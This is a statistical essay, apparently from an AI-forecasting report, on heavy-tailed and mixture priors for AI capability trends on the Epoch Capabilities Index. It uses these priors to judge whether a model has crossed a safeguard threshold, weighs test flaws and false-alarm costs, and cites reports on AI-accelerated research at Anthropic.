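| All 17 and the step up to GPT-4 | about 2 | 6.9 |
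| All except Claude 3 Opus and o1-mini | none (the normal fits best) | 0.3 |

Adding one result therefore moves the odds from nearly even to 7 to 1 in favor of the heavier tail. An analyst who instead dropped the two largest surprises as unrepresentative would conclude that the tails are normal.

The assumption of a constant spread also matters. The gaps between records run from 16 days to almost a year, and a forecaster would reasonably have been less certain over the longer ones. If the spread grows with the square root of the waiting time, Claude 3 Opus's shortfall after 352 days is no longer remarkable. o3's surprise then becomes the second largest, after o1-mini's, because although it was only 1.8 points, it came after just 16 days.

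The calculation also uses growth rates that nobody knew in 2024, which makes o1 look less surprising than it was at the old rate. It treats the surprises as independent, but o1's jump had the same cause as o1-mini's, so the data provide less evidence than the calculation assumes.

### A mixture with a break built in

A mixture prior treats a break as a separate possibility instead of expecting one curve to cover both ordinary scatter and rare jumps:

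p(x) = (1 − ε) · N(x; m, s²) + ε · N(x; m, τ²)

N(x; m, s²) is a normal density with centre *m* and standard deviation *s*. The narrow part describes ordinary progress around the trend. The wide part, with standard deviation τ, describes breaks.

Both spreads come from the same 17 surprises. The standard deviation of the 15 ordinary ones gives *s* = 1.4 points, and the root mean square of the two large ones, +5.3 and −5.5, gives τ = 5.4 points. If we set ε at 0.1, close to the share of index steps that were breaks, the chance of a result more than 6 points above the trend is 1.3%, and the chance of one more than 10 points above is 0.3%. Both figures are close to those for the Student-t with ν = 3.

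The surprises are about three-quarters as likely under this mixture as under the best Student-t, which is too small a difference to show which shape is better. The mixture's advantage is that people can examine and dispute each number separately. Someone who thinks breaks have become more common can raise ε without changing the assumed scatter in quiet periods, whereas changing ν alters the whole curve. The mixture also gives the probability that a particular surprise came from its wide part, which with these numbers is 20% for a result 3 points above the trend and 92% for one 5 points above.

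If ε is set to the observed share of large misses, the mixture will produce too few of them, because a normal distribution with a spread of 5.4 still puts 42% of its probability within 3 points of the centre, where nobody would call a result a break. For 10% of results to fall more than 4 points from the trend, ε has to be about 0.21 rather than 0.10. The higher value raises the chance of a result more than 6 points above the trend from 1.3% to 2.8%.

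The value of τ is even less certain than ε because it rests on two observations. Using a normal distribution for the wide part also makes breaks several times larger than τ practically impossible, which is a strong assumption to base on so few cases. An evaluator can weaken this assumption by using a Student-t distribution instead.

### Breaks that arrive over time

A fixed ε takes no account of how far ahead the forecast looks. A model due in a year leaves more time for someone to invent a new training method than a model due in a month. If breaks arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of at least one within *h* years is

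1 − e^(−λh)

If the ECI record contains one break, the mean estimate of λ is 0.46, which gives a 3.8% probability of at least one break within a month and 37% within a year. Across the 95% interval for λ, the one-year probability ranges from 3% to 76%.

To obtain a full prior, the evaluator averages over the possible number of breaks, *k*:

p(x) = Σ (e^(−λh)(λh)^k / k!) · N(x; m, s² + kτ²)

Each break adds τ² to the variance, and the trend gives the centre *m* for the forecast date. If *s* and τ keep the values above, the chance of a result more than 6 points above the trend is 0.5% at one month and 5.9% at one year. These figures hold ordinary scatter fixed, but in practice scatter would also grow with the horizon, so the year-ahead prior should be wider still.

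A longer horizon raises the chance of a large miss, but it does not necessarily make the tails heavier relative to the distribution's width. In this example, the chance of a result more than 4 of the prior's standard deviations above the centre is 0.4% at one month and 0.3% at one year. Over a longer period, the breaks included in the prior account for more of its spread, so each one is smaller relative to the standard deviation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found a similar effect in simulated technology costs. When they drew yearly shocks from a Student-t with 3 or 7 degrees of freedom, forecast errors increased mostly at short horizons.

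The formula describes level jumps, but after a slope change the miss keeps growing. Suppose the slope goes from 6 to 14 points a year at a random moment during the coming year. By the end of the year, the old trend will be too low by up to 8 points, and by 4 on average. An evaluator forecasting far ahead should therefore include uncertainty about the slope as well as occasional jumps.

### Tail weight from short data

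Even if a trend could never break, a forecast based on a few points should have heavy tails. Suppose that results scatter normally around a straight line, and an analyst fits the line to *n* points. For a new result *y* at date *t*, with predicted value ŷ,

(y − ŷ) / (s · √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²))

follows a Student-t distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 represents scatter in the new result, and the other two terms represent uncertainty about the line's height and slope. That uncertainty grows as *t* moves away from the average date t̄.

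The tails are heavy because the analyst has to estimate *s* from the same few points used to fit the line. If those points happen to lie unusually close to the line, the estimated scatter is too small and an ordinary miss looks very large. Fitting a slope and an intercept uses two degrees of freedom, which leaves *n* − 2 for estimating the scatter.

Having few records can account for much of an apparent break. o1-mini was 4.8 spreads above the prediction based on the five records available in early September 2024. The probability of a result at least that high is less than one in a million under a normal distribution but 0.8% under a Student-t distribution, the same as for a result 2.4 spreads above the prediction under a normal distribution.

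Farmer and Lafond tested this idea on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. If an analyst estimates the drift and volatility from *m* yearly changes, the standardised error should follow a Student-t with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean square τ years ahead (here τ is a number of years, not the spread of a break) should be

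((m − 1)/(m − 3)) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks accumulating, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. The first factor accounts for not knowing the volatility, and for *m* = 5 it doubles the mean square.

They made 6,391 forecasts from past points in the technologies' histories, each using only five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The simple random walk predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. When they allowed 63% of each year's shock to carry over into the next year, the errors fitted the Student-t well. They chose the 63% to match the errors, so the overall size of the errors doesn't independently test the model. But they found little evidence of heavy tails beyond those that short data produce. Simulations in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) support the theory. Standardised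 errors were normal when the true volatility was known and close to a Student-t when it had to be estimated, with a slight departure at *m* = 5.

If an analyst standardises past surprises using spreads estimated from short histories, the fitted ν will already include the effect of having little data, so adding the *n* − 2 correction would count the same uncertainty twice. A cleaner method is to find the probability of each past result under its own Student-t forecast and convert that to the equivalent normal surprise, as with o1-mini's 2.4. Any heaviness that remains in the tails is evidence of breaks or of a misspecified trend.

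### Why the two tails differ

A frontier score can rise a great deal in one step, but it cannot fall. The shortfall in a step between records therefore cannot exceed the expected gain, which was typically about 1.8 points. Claude 3 Opus could fall 5.5 points short only because the forecast had been adding expected progress for almost a year. Fitting a symmetric Student-t means using this shortfall to estimate the chance of large upward jumps, although a slow year has little in common with the new training methods that can produce such jumps.

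A prior for the next model's true capability, rather than for the next record, needs a real lower tail, because a developer may release a smaller model or a training run may disappoint. A list of records omits models that fall short, so the evaluator would have to estimate the lower tail from all releases of the relevant kind.

In a mixture, the evaluator can give the two sides different weights:

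p(x) = (1 − ε₁ − ε₂) · N(x; m, s²) + ε₁ · H₁(x) + ε₂ · H₂(x)

H₁ is the upper half of a wide normal distribution and H₂ is the lower half of another, each rescaled so that its total probability is 1. The two halves can have different spreads.

The base rate of about 10% counts only upward breaks, but the symmetric mixture puts half of that probability below the trend. Putting all of it above the trend doubles the chance of a result more than 6 points above, from 1.3% to 2.7%. Raising ε₁ to 0.21, so that 10% of results are more than 4 points above the trend, increases that chance to nearly 6%. Neither change alters the base rate or τ, so an evaluator who reports only ε has not specified the tail.

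Fitting a separate ν to each side would be more flexible, but the dataset has only 11 positive surprises and 6 negative ones. A simpler approach is to set the upper tail from the count of breaks and choose the lower tail by judgement.

### Heavy tails in measurement and energy forecasting

Researchers in other fields have much larger records of errors divided by stated uncertainty. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared old physical measurements with later, more accurate ones. For each quantity, he calculated

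x = (a − A)/Δ

where *A* is the old value, Δ its stated standard error and *a* the new value. He kept only pairs in which the new error was at least four times smaller, so that the new value could stand in for the truth. The data included 79 pairs for elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of nuclei and 76 for neutron scattering. About 5% of the old values were more than 4 standard errors off, roughly 700 times the share that a normal distribution implies.

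Shlyakhter applied the same method to forecasts, using half the distance between the low and high projections as the standard deviation. One set covered United Nations population projections for 1985. Another covered official US projections of 1990 energy production and consumption in more than 170 sectors of the economy, which Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues studied in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (1994). Triangular distributions did even worse than normal ones because they give no probability to results outside their limits.

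To describe these errors, Shlyakhter assumed that each one is normal but that its true standard deviation is some multiple *t* of the stated one. The multiple is never below 1, and above 1 it follows half of a normal curve of width *u*. Averaging over *t* gives a distribution with a roughly exponential tail. For *u* of at least 1 and *x* of at least 3, the chance of an error larger than *x* in either direction is about

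e^(−x/(0.7u + 0.6))

If *u* is zero, the stated uncertainties are correct and the distribution is normal. Shlyakhter found that *u* was about 1 for measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections. With *u* = 1, an interval has to extend 3.8 standard errors each way, instead of 1.96, to cover 95% of outcomes. With *u* = 3, the formula gives about 8 standard errors.

Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, used a much larger sample of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took every pair of measurements of the same quantity, rather than only comparing old values with new ones, and divided the difference by their combined uncertainty. Student-t distributions fitted far better than any other shape he tried. The table shows how often errors or disagreements exceeded 5 units of stated uncertainty. The figures for Shlyakhter's data come from Shlyakhter's formula.

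| Data | Fitted shape | Beyond 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements, Shlyakhter | *u* ≈ 1 | about 2% |
| Population and energy projections, Shlyakhter | *u* ≈ 3 | about 16% |
| Medical studies, Bailey | ν = 3.3 | 2.0% |
| Particle physics, Bailey | ν = 2.8 | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics, Bailey | ν = 2.0 | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories, Bailey | ν = 1.6 | 12% |
| Normal distribution | | 0.00006% |

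Greater care made the tails lighter but did not remove them. When Bailey looked only at measurements of physical standards by six leading national laboratories, ν rose to about 10. The same laboratories' chemical measurements still had a ν of about 2.

An exponential tail eventually becomes much lighter than a Student-t tail, so the two studies disagree about the largest errors. The treatment of outliers probably explains part of the disagreement. Shlyakhter excluded measurements that were off by 10 or more standard errors, to remove blunders. Bailey points out that earlier studies reporting exponential tails had all dropped some data, and that the largest of them had rejected the most discordant 20%.

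The energy data involved an even larger exclusion. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) omitted projections more than 100 spreads from the outcome because, he argued, uncertainty in the model's inputs could not explain them. By his figures, that removed 144 of 544 projections, or about a quarter. He fitted *u* = 3.4 to the rest, so it describes only the errors left after the worst were removed. An analyst who drops the step up to GPT-4 from the ECI record makes a similar choice on a smaller scale.

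Bailey's explanation for the Student-t shape also starts from errors whose true spread differs from the stated one. Researchers look for hidden mistakes by checking whether results agree under different conditions. Large mistakes usually show up and small ones often don't. If there are *N* independent checks, and the frequency of possible mistakes falls with their size as a power law with exponent α, the published errors approximately follow a Student-t with

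ν = N − 1 + α

With α = 1, a ν of 2 or 3 corresponds to two or three independent checks. A number that small is plausible because checks in one laboratory usually share people, equipment and theory.

### Does the analogy carry over to AI?

The resemblance is closest for forecasts in which people state their own uncertainty. In the small set of AI forecasts with published distributions, 4 of 15 results (27%) fell outside the 90% interval or had a stated probability below 5%. Shlyakhter's distribution puts about a third of results outside a nominal 90% interval when *u* = 1, as for physicists, and more than half when *u* = 3, as for energy forecasters. AI forecasters look about as overconfident as the physicists and less so than the energy forecasters. But the plausible range for the 27% is 10% to 52%, so they could also be perfectly calibrated or nearly as overconfident as the energy forecasters.

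The energy projections may also overstate how heavy the tails should be. Their low and high figures came from running a model with different assumptions about factors such as economic growth, and Shlyakhter had to assume that the range was meant to cover 68% of outcomes. Someone who gives a 90% interval for a benchmark score states the intended coverage explicitly, so a large *u* from the energy data should not be applied directly to benchmark forecasts.

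A capability prior based on a fitted trend is closer to Farmer and Lafond's work, because its spread comes from past scatter rather than a person's confidence. Their result is an argument against very heavy tails. Their data included several clear changes of trend, yet the forecast errors still fitted a Student-t distribution, and the shortness of the data series could explain its heavy tails. However, most of their series tracked the yearly costs of industrial products, and they kept only technologies that had shown significant improvement. Their forecasts also erred systematically at long horizons, where progress was slightly slower than predicted, whereas the clearest break in the AI index was towards faster progress.

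Measurement errors also differ in kind from breaks in AI trends. A measurement error is a mistake about a fixed quantity that other laboratories can measure again, whereas an AI trend breaks because developers change how they train models. One such change can affect every benchmark at once, so the main breaks in the ECI may all come from one event, while Bailey could pool thousands of quantities. His results are good evidence that experts' stated uncertainties generally leave out important sources of error, but we can't use them to estimate how often AI developers will find a better method.

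Bailey's ν applies more directly to errors in the test result itself. Part of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 on FrontierMath, for example, may reflect hidden differences between testers of the kind he studied. A ν of 2 or 3 borrowed from his work is therefore easier to justify for the measurement error than for the capability prior.

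## What does a heavier tail change when a model is judged against a threshold?

A heavier tail makes little difference when a model scores about where the trend predicted, but when the score is far above the trend, it can change whether the evaluator thinks the model has crossed the threshold. In the example below, moving 1% of the prior probability into a wide tail raises the chance that a model is over the threshold from 8% to 47%. This assumes that the test can be trusted, but a surprising score is also a reason to doubt the test.

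### The conformity probability

Like AI evaluators, inspectors of manufactured goods measure something with an imperfect instrument and then have to decide whether its true value is within a limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which reproduces an international guide known as JCGM 106, defines the "conformance probability" as the probability that an item fulfils a specified requirement. The conformity probability of an AI model is the same quantity applied to capability. It is the probability, given the prior and the measurement, that the model's true capability is on the permitted side of a threshold.

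Suppose that a model needs stronger safeguards if its true capability is above 157 on some index. The trend gives a normal prior centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 2. A test then gives a score of 160 with a standard error of 2. If the test errors are also normal, the distribution after the test is normal too, with centre *y* and standard deviation *u*:

y = (w₀ · 150 + w₁ · 160) / (w₀ + w₁)

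u = 1 / √(w₀ + w₁)

Each weight is 1 divided by the squared uncertainty of its source. Here both weights are 1/4, so *y* is 155 and *u* is 1.41. The threshold of 157 is (157 − 155)/1.41 = 1.41 standard deviations above *y*. The conformity probability is the normal probability of a value below that point, which is 92%. The model therefore has an 8% chance of being above the threshold, although its score was 3 points above it.

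An evaluator who ignored the prior would have put that chance at 93%. According to OIML, inspectors often ignore it because they assume they know too little beforehand to affect the decision. That assumption would be wrong in this example, because the prior is as precise as the test.

The guide's method requires an item to have an essentially unique true value and assumes the inspector has corrected for every known systematic error. Both conditions are harder to guarantee for an AI model than for a steel block. If a model's performance varies greatly with the harness, it has no single true capability until the evaluator specifies the harness.

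### Adding a small chance of a break

Now suppose the evaluator uses a mixture prior that combines the same narrow component with a wide one. The wide component is also centred on 150, but it has a standard deviation of 10 and a weight, ε, of 1%. The calculation has four steps.

1. Find how probable each component made the result. The variance of a test score is the variance of the component plus the variance of the test error. The narrow component therefore predicts scores with a standard deviation of √(4 + 4) = 2.83, and the wide one predicts them with √(100 + 4) = 10.2. The densities at 160 are 0.00027 and 0.0242, so the result was 89 times as probable under the wide component.
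2. Update the weights. The odds on the wide component were 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 89 gives about 0.9 to 1. Its weight rises from 1% to 47%.
3. Find the chance of exceeding the threshold under each component. The narrow one gives 8%, as before. Under the wide one, the estimate is 159.6 with a standard deviation of 1.96, which gives 91%.
4. Average the two chances using the new weights: 0.47 × 91% + 0.53 × 8% = 47%.

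The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε.

| ε | Chance above 157 before the test | New weight of the wide component | Chance above 157 after a score of 160 | Conformity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 8% | 15% | 85% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 47% | 47% | 53% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 82% | 76% | 24% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 91% | 83% | 17% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 96% | 87% | 13% |

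Before the test, the chance of exceeding the threshold rises almost in proportion to ε, so raising ε from 1% to 10% multiplies the chance by about nine. After the surprising score of 160, the same change less than doubles the chance, from 47% to 83%. An evaluator planning how many models will need safeguards therefore has to estimate ε carefully, while one interpreting a score of 160 mainly has to avoid setting ε near zero.

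Because of the factor of 89, once ε is well above 1/89, or about 1%, most of the weight moves to the wide component and the exact starting value matters much less. Below that level it matters a great deal, as the difference between 0.1% and 1% shows. The count of breaks in the Epoch Capabilities Index left a plausible range of about 0.5% to 26% for the base rate. If the evaluator sets ε to the base rate, the chance that the model is above the threshold runs from 33% to 88% over that range. This is a wide range, but even its lower end is four times the 8% from the normal prior.

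The chance also depends on the spread of the wide component. With a spread of 5.4 points instead of 10, as the two largest surprises in the index suggested, the chance would be 35% at an ε of 1% and 73% at an ε of 10%. A much wider component does not necessarily raise the chance, because it spreads its probability over so many values that less falls on scores near 160. With a spread of 30 and an ε of 1%, the chance is again 35%.

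A Student-t prior can replace the mixture. With 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2, it gives a 2% chance of exceeding 157 before the test and a 73% chance after it, close to the results for a mixture with ε between 5% and 10%.

### Why normal distributions split the difference

With a normal prior and normal test errors, the estimate is a weighted average of the trend and the score, and the weights don't depend on how far apart the two are. In this example the weights are equal, so the estimate is always halfway between them. Its standard deviation stays at 1.41 whether the trend and the score agree perfectly or differ by 50 points. The evaluator ends up confident in a value near 155, although 155 is 2.5 standard deviations from both.

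The table compares the normal prior with the mixture at an ε of 5%.

| Test score | Estimate, normal prior | Estimate, mixture | Chance above 157, normal prior | Chance above 157, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154 | 152.0 | 152.1 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 156 | 153.0 | 153.3 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 158 | 154.0 | 155.4 | 2% | 25% |
| 160 | 155.0 | 158.8 | 8% | 76% |
| 162 | 156.0 | 161.4 | 24% | 98% |

The two priors give almost the same estimate for a score of 154, but by 162 the mixture barely affects the estimate. Between scores of 158 and 160, a difference of one standard error, the chance of being over the threshold rises from 25% to 76%. An evaluator using the mixture should therefore expect a borderline conclusion to change when someone repeats the test or refits the index.

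The slope of the log-density explains the difference. The most probable value is where the slopes from the prior and from the measurement cancel out. For a normal prior with standard deviation *s*, the slope at a distance *x* from the centre is *x*/*s*², ignoring its sign, so it grows without limit. For a Student-t prior, it is

(ν + 1)x / (νs² + x²)

This slope rises until *x* reaches *s*√ν, then falls towards zero. With *s* = 2 and ν = 3, the slope 10 points from the centre is 0.36, compared with 2.5 for the normal. The most probable value is about 158.4 instead of 155. A heavy-tailed prior therefore has a strong effect on scores near the trend and a weak one on scores far from it.

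The statistician Philip Dawid gave mathematical conditions for this behaviour in 1973. O'Hagan and Pericchi review the later theory in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (2012), covering problems that range from one observation of one unknown to models with many unknowns. They warn that the results do not begin to address models as complex as those in routine use. The theory is a good guide to the example here, which has one score and one unknown, but it guarantees much less for an index that estimates hundreds of capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

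Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi argue for heavy tails on practical grounds. Earlier data may reveal a lot about a prior's centre and scale but very little about its tails, which are crucial when the prior and the new data conflict. They suggest that standard light-tailed priors may be called "dogmatic". The criticism fits the normal prior in this example, because an evaluator who chose it for convenience would also, probably unintentionally, have set the chance of exceeding the threshold at 1 in 4,300.

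Widening the normal prior works less well than using the mixture. The mixture with an ε of 5% has a standard deviation of 2.97. A normal prior with that standard deviation would put the chance of exceeding the threshold at 47% after a score of 160, compared with 76% for the mixture. It would also give the trend less weight when scores are ordinary and the evaluator has no reason to distrust the trend.

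### Testing for prior-data conflict

An evaluator can check how surprising a score is before updating on it. In 1980, George Box proposed comparing the data with the distribution that the prior and the measurement model together predict. A very improbable result is a warning that either the prior or the measurement model could be wrong, but as *A limit result for the prior predictive* points out, the check does not separate these two possible faults.

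Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, separate the two. They first ask whether the data would be surprising at every possible true value. If so, the measurement model has failed, and there is no point in checking the prior. If it passes, they reduce the data to a minimal sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything the data reveal about the unknown quantity, and compare that summary with its predicted distribution. For normal distributions, the probability of a result at least as far from the centre in either direction is

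p = 2(1 − Φ(|score − prior centre| / √(prior variance + error variance)))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the example, the score is 10/√8 = 3.5 standard deviations from the centre, and *p* is 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,500, which is a clear conflict. Dividing by the prior's standard deviation alone would have ignored the error in the test and made the score look 5 standard deviations from the centre.

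Under the mixture, *p* is 0.017 when ε is 5% and 0.033 when ε is 10%. The result is still unusual, but the evaluator had allowed for it. A conflict with the normal prior is therefore partly a sign that the prior left out a possibility the evaluator would have accepted if asked.

Evans and Moshonov prove that once the summary is known, the remaining details of the data do not depend on the prior. If a test's total score is a sufficient summary, an evaluator therefore can't use the pattern of right and wrong answers to judge whether the prior was reasonable, but can use it to detect a faulty test. If a model solves the hardest old problems and fails easy new ones, the evaluator should suspect leaked answers before concluding that the trend has broken.

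More data reduces the harm from a bad prior if the measurement model is right. If a much longer test gave the same score of 160 with a standard error of 1, even the normal prior would put the chance of exceeding 157 at 87%. Evans and Moshonov emphasise that no amount of data fixes a wrong measurement model. For example, running a test again on the same leaked problems would reduce the stated error and make the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer.

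#### Mixture priors in clinical trials

Medical statisticians use mixture priors to protect against this kind of conflict. A clinical trial compares a new treatment with a control group, and researchers often have data on similar control groups from earlier trials. *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) turns those earlier results into a prior for the new control group. The trial can then recruit fewer patients, which makes it faster, cheaper and possibly more ethical. But if the new patients differ from the old ones, it would be inappropriate to rely too much on the historical data.

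The remedy is to add a vague or weakly informative component to the historical prior, as NIBR's *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach* explains. If the new control group resembles the earlier ones, the narrow historical component keeps most of its weight and the trial benefits from the old data. Otherwise, the weight shifts to the added component. Jesse (2026), in *Bayesian Information Borrowing*, extends the approach to trials that follow patients over time.

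The mathematics applies directly to capability priors, but when old and new data disagree, preferring the new data is safer in trials. Trial researchers measure the new control group themselves under a fixed protocol, so they have good reason to trust the new data. An AI evaluator may be looking at a developer's own score on a public benchmark, and has less reason to assume it is right.

### What if the test is wrong?

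The calculations so far allow for the trend being wrong but assume that the test has only ordinary noise. Leaked problems, grading errors or an unusual harness can also distort a score, and the famous benchmark jumps raised all three concerns. An evaluator who gives the prior a heavy tail but treats test errors as normally distributed is assuming in advance that when the trend and the score disagree by a lot, the trend is wrong.

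Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, write that analysts choose where to put heavy tails so that a conflict is resolved in favour of the source they consider more credible. If the prior stays normal and only the test errors have heavy tails, a score of 160 makes the evaluator doubt the test and keep their estimate near 150.

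To allow for both possibilities, let δ be the probability that the test is badly flawed, and suppose that a badly flawed test's error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 2. This gives four cases, because the model may or may not come from the wide part of the prior and the test may or may not be flawed. The table shows the probability that the model is above 157 given a score of 160.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 1% | δ = 5% | δ = 10% |
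|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 8% | 4% | 1% | 0.8% |
| ε = 1% | 47% | 32% | 14% | 8% |
| ε = 5% | 76% | 66% | 42% | 28% |
| ε = 10% | 83% | 77% | 58% | 43% |

If there is even a modest chance that the test is flawed, the exact value of ε matters again. At a δ of 5%, raising ε from 1% to 10% raises the chance of being over the threshold from 14% to 58%. The score shows that something unusual happened, but in this example a score of 160 is equally likely under a break in capability or a fault in the test. The evaluator therefore has to choose between them based on how likely each was before the test.

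When ε and δ are both 5%, there is a 44% probability that the model broke from trend and the test is sound, and the same probability that the model is ordinary and the test is flawed. The average estimate is 155, as with the normal prior, but the distribution now has two peaks, near 150 and 160, which reporting only the average would hide. A more extreme score would not settle which explanation is right, because a score of 165 would raise the chance of exceeding the threshold only from 42% to 50%.

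A second test is much more informative if it can't share the first one's fault. Suppose another evaluator writes new problems, uses a different grader and also gets 160 with a standard error of 2. The chance that the model is above 157 then rises from 42% to about 95%, because two independent tests are very unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. If the second test reused the same problems, a leak could explain both scores, and the chance would hardly change.

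In the example, test faults are equally likely to raise or lower a score, which may be wrong in a particular case. Leaks only raise scores, while a poor harness usually lowers them. If the threshold concerns what users could do with good software, a higher score from a better harness is not an error.

### False alarms and missed crossings

The evaluator's decision should depend on the consequences of each kind of error as well as the probability of a crossing. After a false alarm, developers apply safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, which can delay its release and make people take later warnings less seriously. After a missed crossing, developers release a dangerous model without those safeguards. They can usually reverse a false alarm after more testing, but may not be able to undo harm from a missed crossing, especially if they have published the model's weights.

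If a missed crossing is *k* times as costly as a false alarm, the evaluator minimises the expected cost by treating the model as over the threshold whenever

chance of being above the threshold > 1 / (1 + k)

With the normal prior's 8%, adding safeguards is justified only if a missed crossing is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm. With an ε of 1% and a reliable test, the probability is 47%, which justifies them even if a missed crossing is only slightly worse than a false alarm. Someone who believes a missed crossing is 50 times as bad would add safeguards with either prior, so the tail matters most to people who think the two errors are closer to equally bad.

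The rule also gives the lowest test score at which the evaluator should add safeguards.

| Cost of a missed crossing compared with a false alarm | Lowest score, normal prior | Lowest score, mixture with ε of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 164.0 | 159.0 |
| 10 times | 160.2 | 157.0 |
| 100 times | 157.4 | 155.1 |

Both columns assume a reliable test. If a missed crossing and unneeded safeguards were equally bad, an evaluator with the normal prior would wait for a score 7 points over the threshold before applying safeguards. The heavier tail lowers that margin to 2 points. Even if a missed crossing were 100 times as bad as unneeded safeguards, the normal prior would not justify safeguards for a model that scored exactly 157.

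Inspectors often use a simpler rule that ignores the prior. They leave a safety margin, called a guard band, between the legal limit and the reading at which they act. The margin can be on either side of the limit, depending on which mistake the rule is meant to prevent, and OIML describes both cases. Police with a typical radar might wait for a reading of 107 km/h before issuing a ticket on a road with a limit of 100, so that they are at least 99.9% sure the driver was speeding. A common rule for showing that a product meets its specification instead requires the measurement to be inside the limit by two standard errors, which keeps the chance of passing a bad item to at most 2.3%.

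In the AI example, the product rule would clear a model only if it scored below 153. Under the mixture with an ε of 5% and a reliable test, acting at 157 would miss about one in ten of the models that are truly over the threshold and raise false alarms in about 0.8% of all tests. Acting at 153 would miss only about one in 400 of those models, but false alarms would rise to 14% of tests. The lower cutoff would therefore add about 115 false alarms for each missed crossing it prevented. With an ε of 10%, models over the threshold would be about twice as common, and that number would fall to about 60. A developer who sets a fixed margin before testing therefore needs a reasonably good estimate of ε, even though the exact value matters less once a trusted test has produced a surprising score.

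OIML treats the choice of margin as a business or policy decision and notes that, for a given test, reducing one kind of error always increases the other. Only a more precise test or less variation among the items can reduce both. Developers want models to keep changing, so for AI the practical way to reduce both errors is to make the test more precise.

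## Should a prior set today carry the tail of the whole record?

A capability prior set in late 2026 should keep a heavy upper tail, although that tail could reasonably be lighter than the whole record implies. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has not had another break like the one in late 2024, but too little time has passed to conclude that it won't. For a forecast a year ahead, uncertainty about the rate of progress matters at least as much as the chance of a sudden jump.

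### Has the trend absorbed the break?

One view is that reasoning models were a one-off change, and that any trend fitted since then already includes their effect. A simple backtest supports this. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the record should have reached about 166 by early September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's report.

The test is partly circular, because the rate of 15 points a year comes from a period that includes the months it is used to predict. A stricter version uses only the six reasoning-model records up to GPT-5, which rise by 14.0 points a year in Epoch AI's September table. Extending that trend to 3 September 2026 gives 165.4, with a 90% interval of 160.0 to 170.7. Astra is again very close to the centre.

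This forecast was nearly exact, but one starting a year earlier would have been much worse. A line through the five records available in early September 2024 would have predicted about 131 for August 2025, and GPT-5 scored 19 points higher.

A quiet period of this length is also fairly likely even if breaks recur. At 0.46 breaks a year, the mean rate estimated from the ECI record, there is a 45% chance of no break in the 20 months between o1 and Astra. That rate already counts the quiet months. An estimate using only the record up to o1 is higher but more uncertain, and gives a 36% chance. Someone who started with even odds that the break was a one-off should now be about 70% confident that it was. If the remaining 30% is assigned to breaks recurring at 0.46 a year, the chance of a result more than 6 points above trend one month ahead is about 0.2%. That is roughly a third of the figure from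 the whole record, but nearly 200 times the chance from ordinary scatter alone.

### Is AI research itself starting to cause breaks?

The opposing view is that breaks will recur because developers keep finding new training methods. Minerva and o1 both came from changes in method, and OpenAI has promised more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* quotes OpenAI president Greg Brockman calling GPT-5.5 "a beginning point" and suggests that the model could become the base for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o was for o1 and o3. No such leap had appeared in the ECI by September, but AI systems now do part of the research, so new methods could arrive faster than before.

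The best evidence on this comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and about 15 interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

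Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

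#### A change of slope at one company

METR's figures describe a slope change, because they compare two rates and the interval excludes an unchanged rate. They don't point to a sudden jump. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 13 points a year on the public ECI, so growing 1.9 times as fast would add about 12 extra points in a year. That is about as much as o1-mini and o1 together added, but it would come at about one point a month, which is less than the ordinary scatter of a single record. Someone who updated the trend after every release would have seen a series of small misses.

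It is harder to tell whether the rate changed once or is still rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its document for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's higher figure includes newer internal models. Three overlapping estimates from the same company are consistent with a rate that is still increasing, but also with a single past change that became easier to measure as results accumulated.

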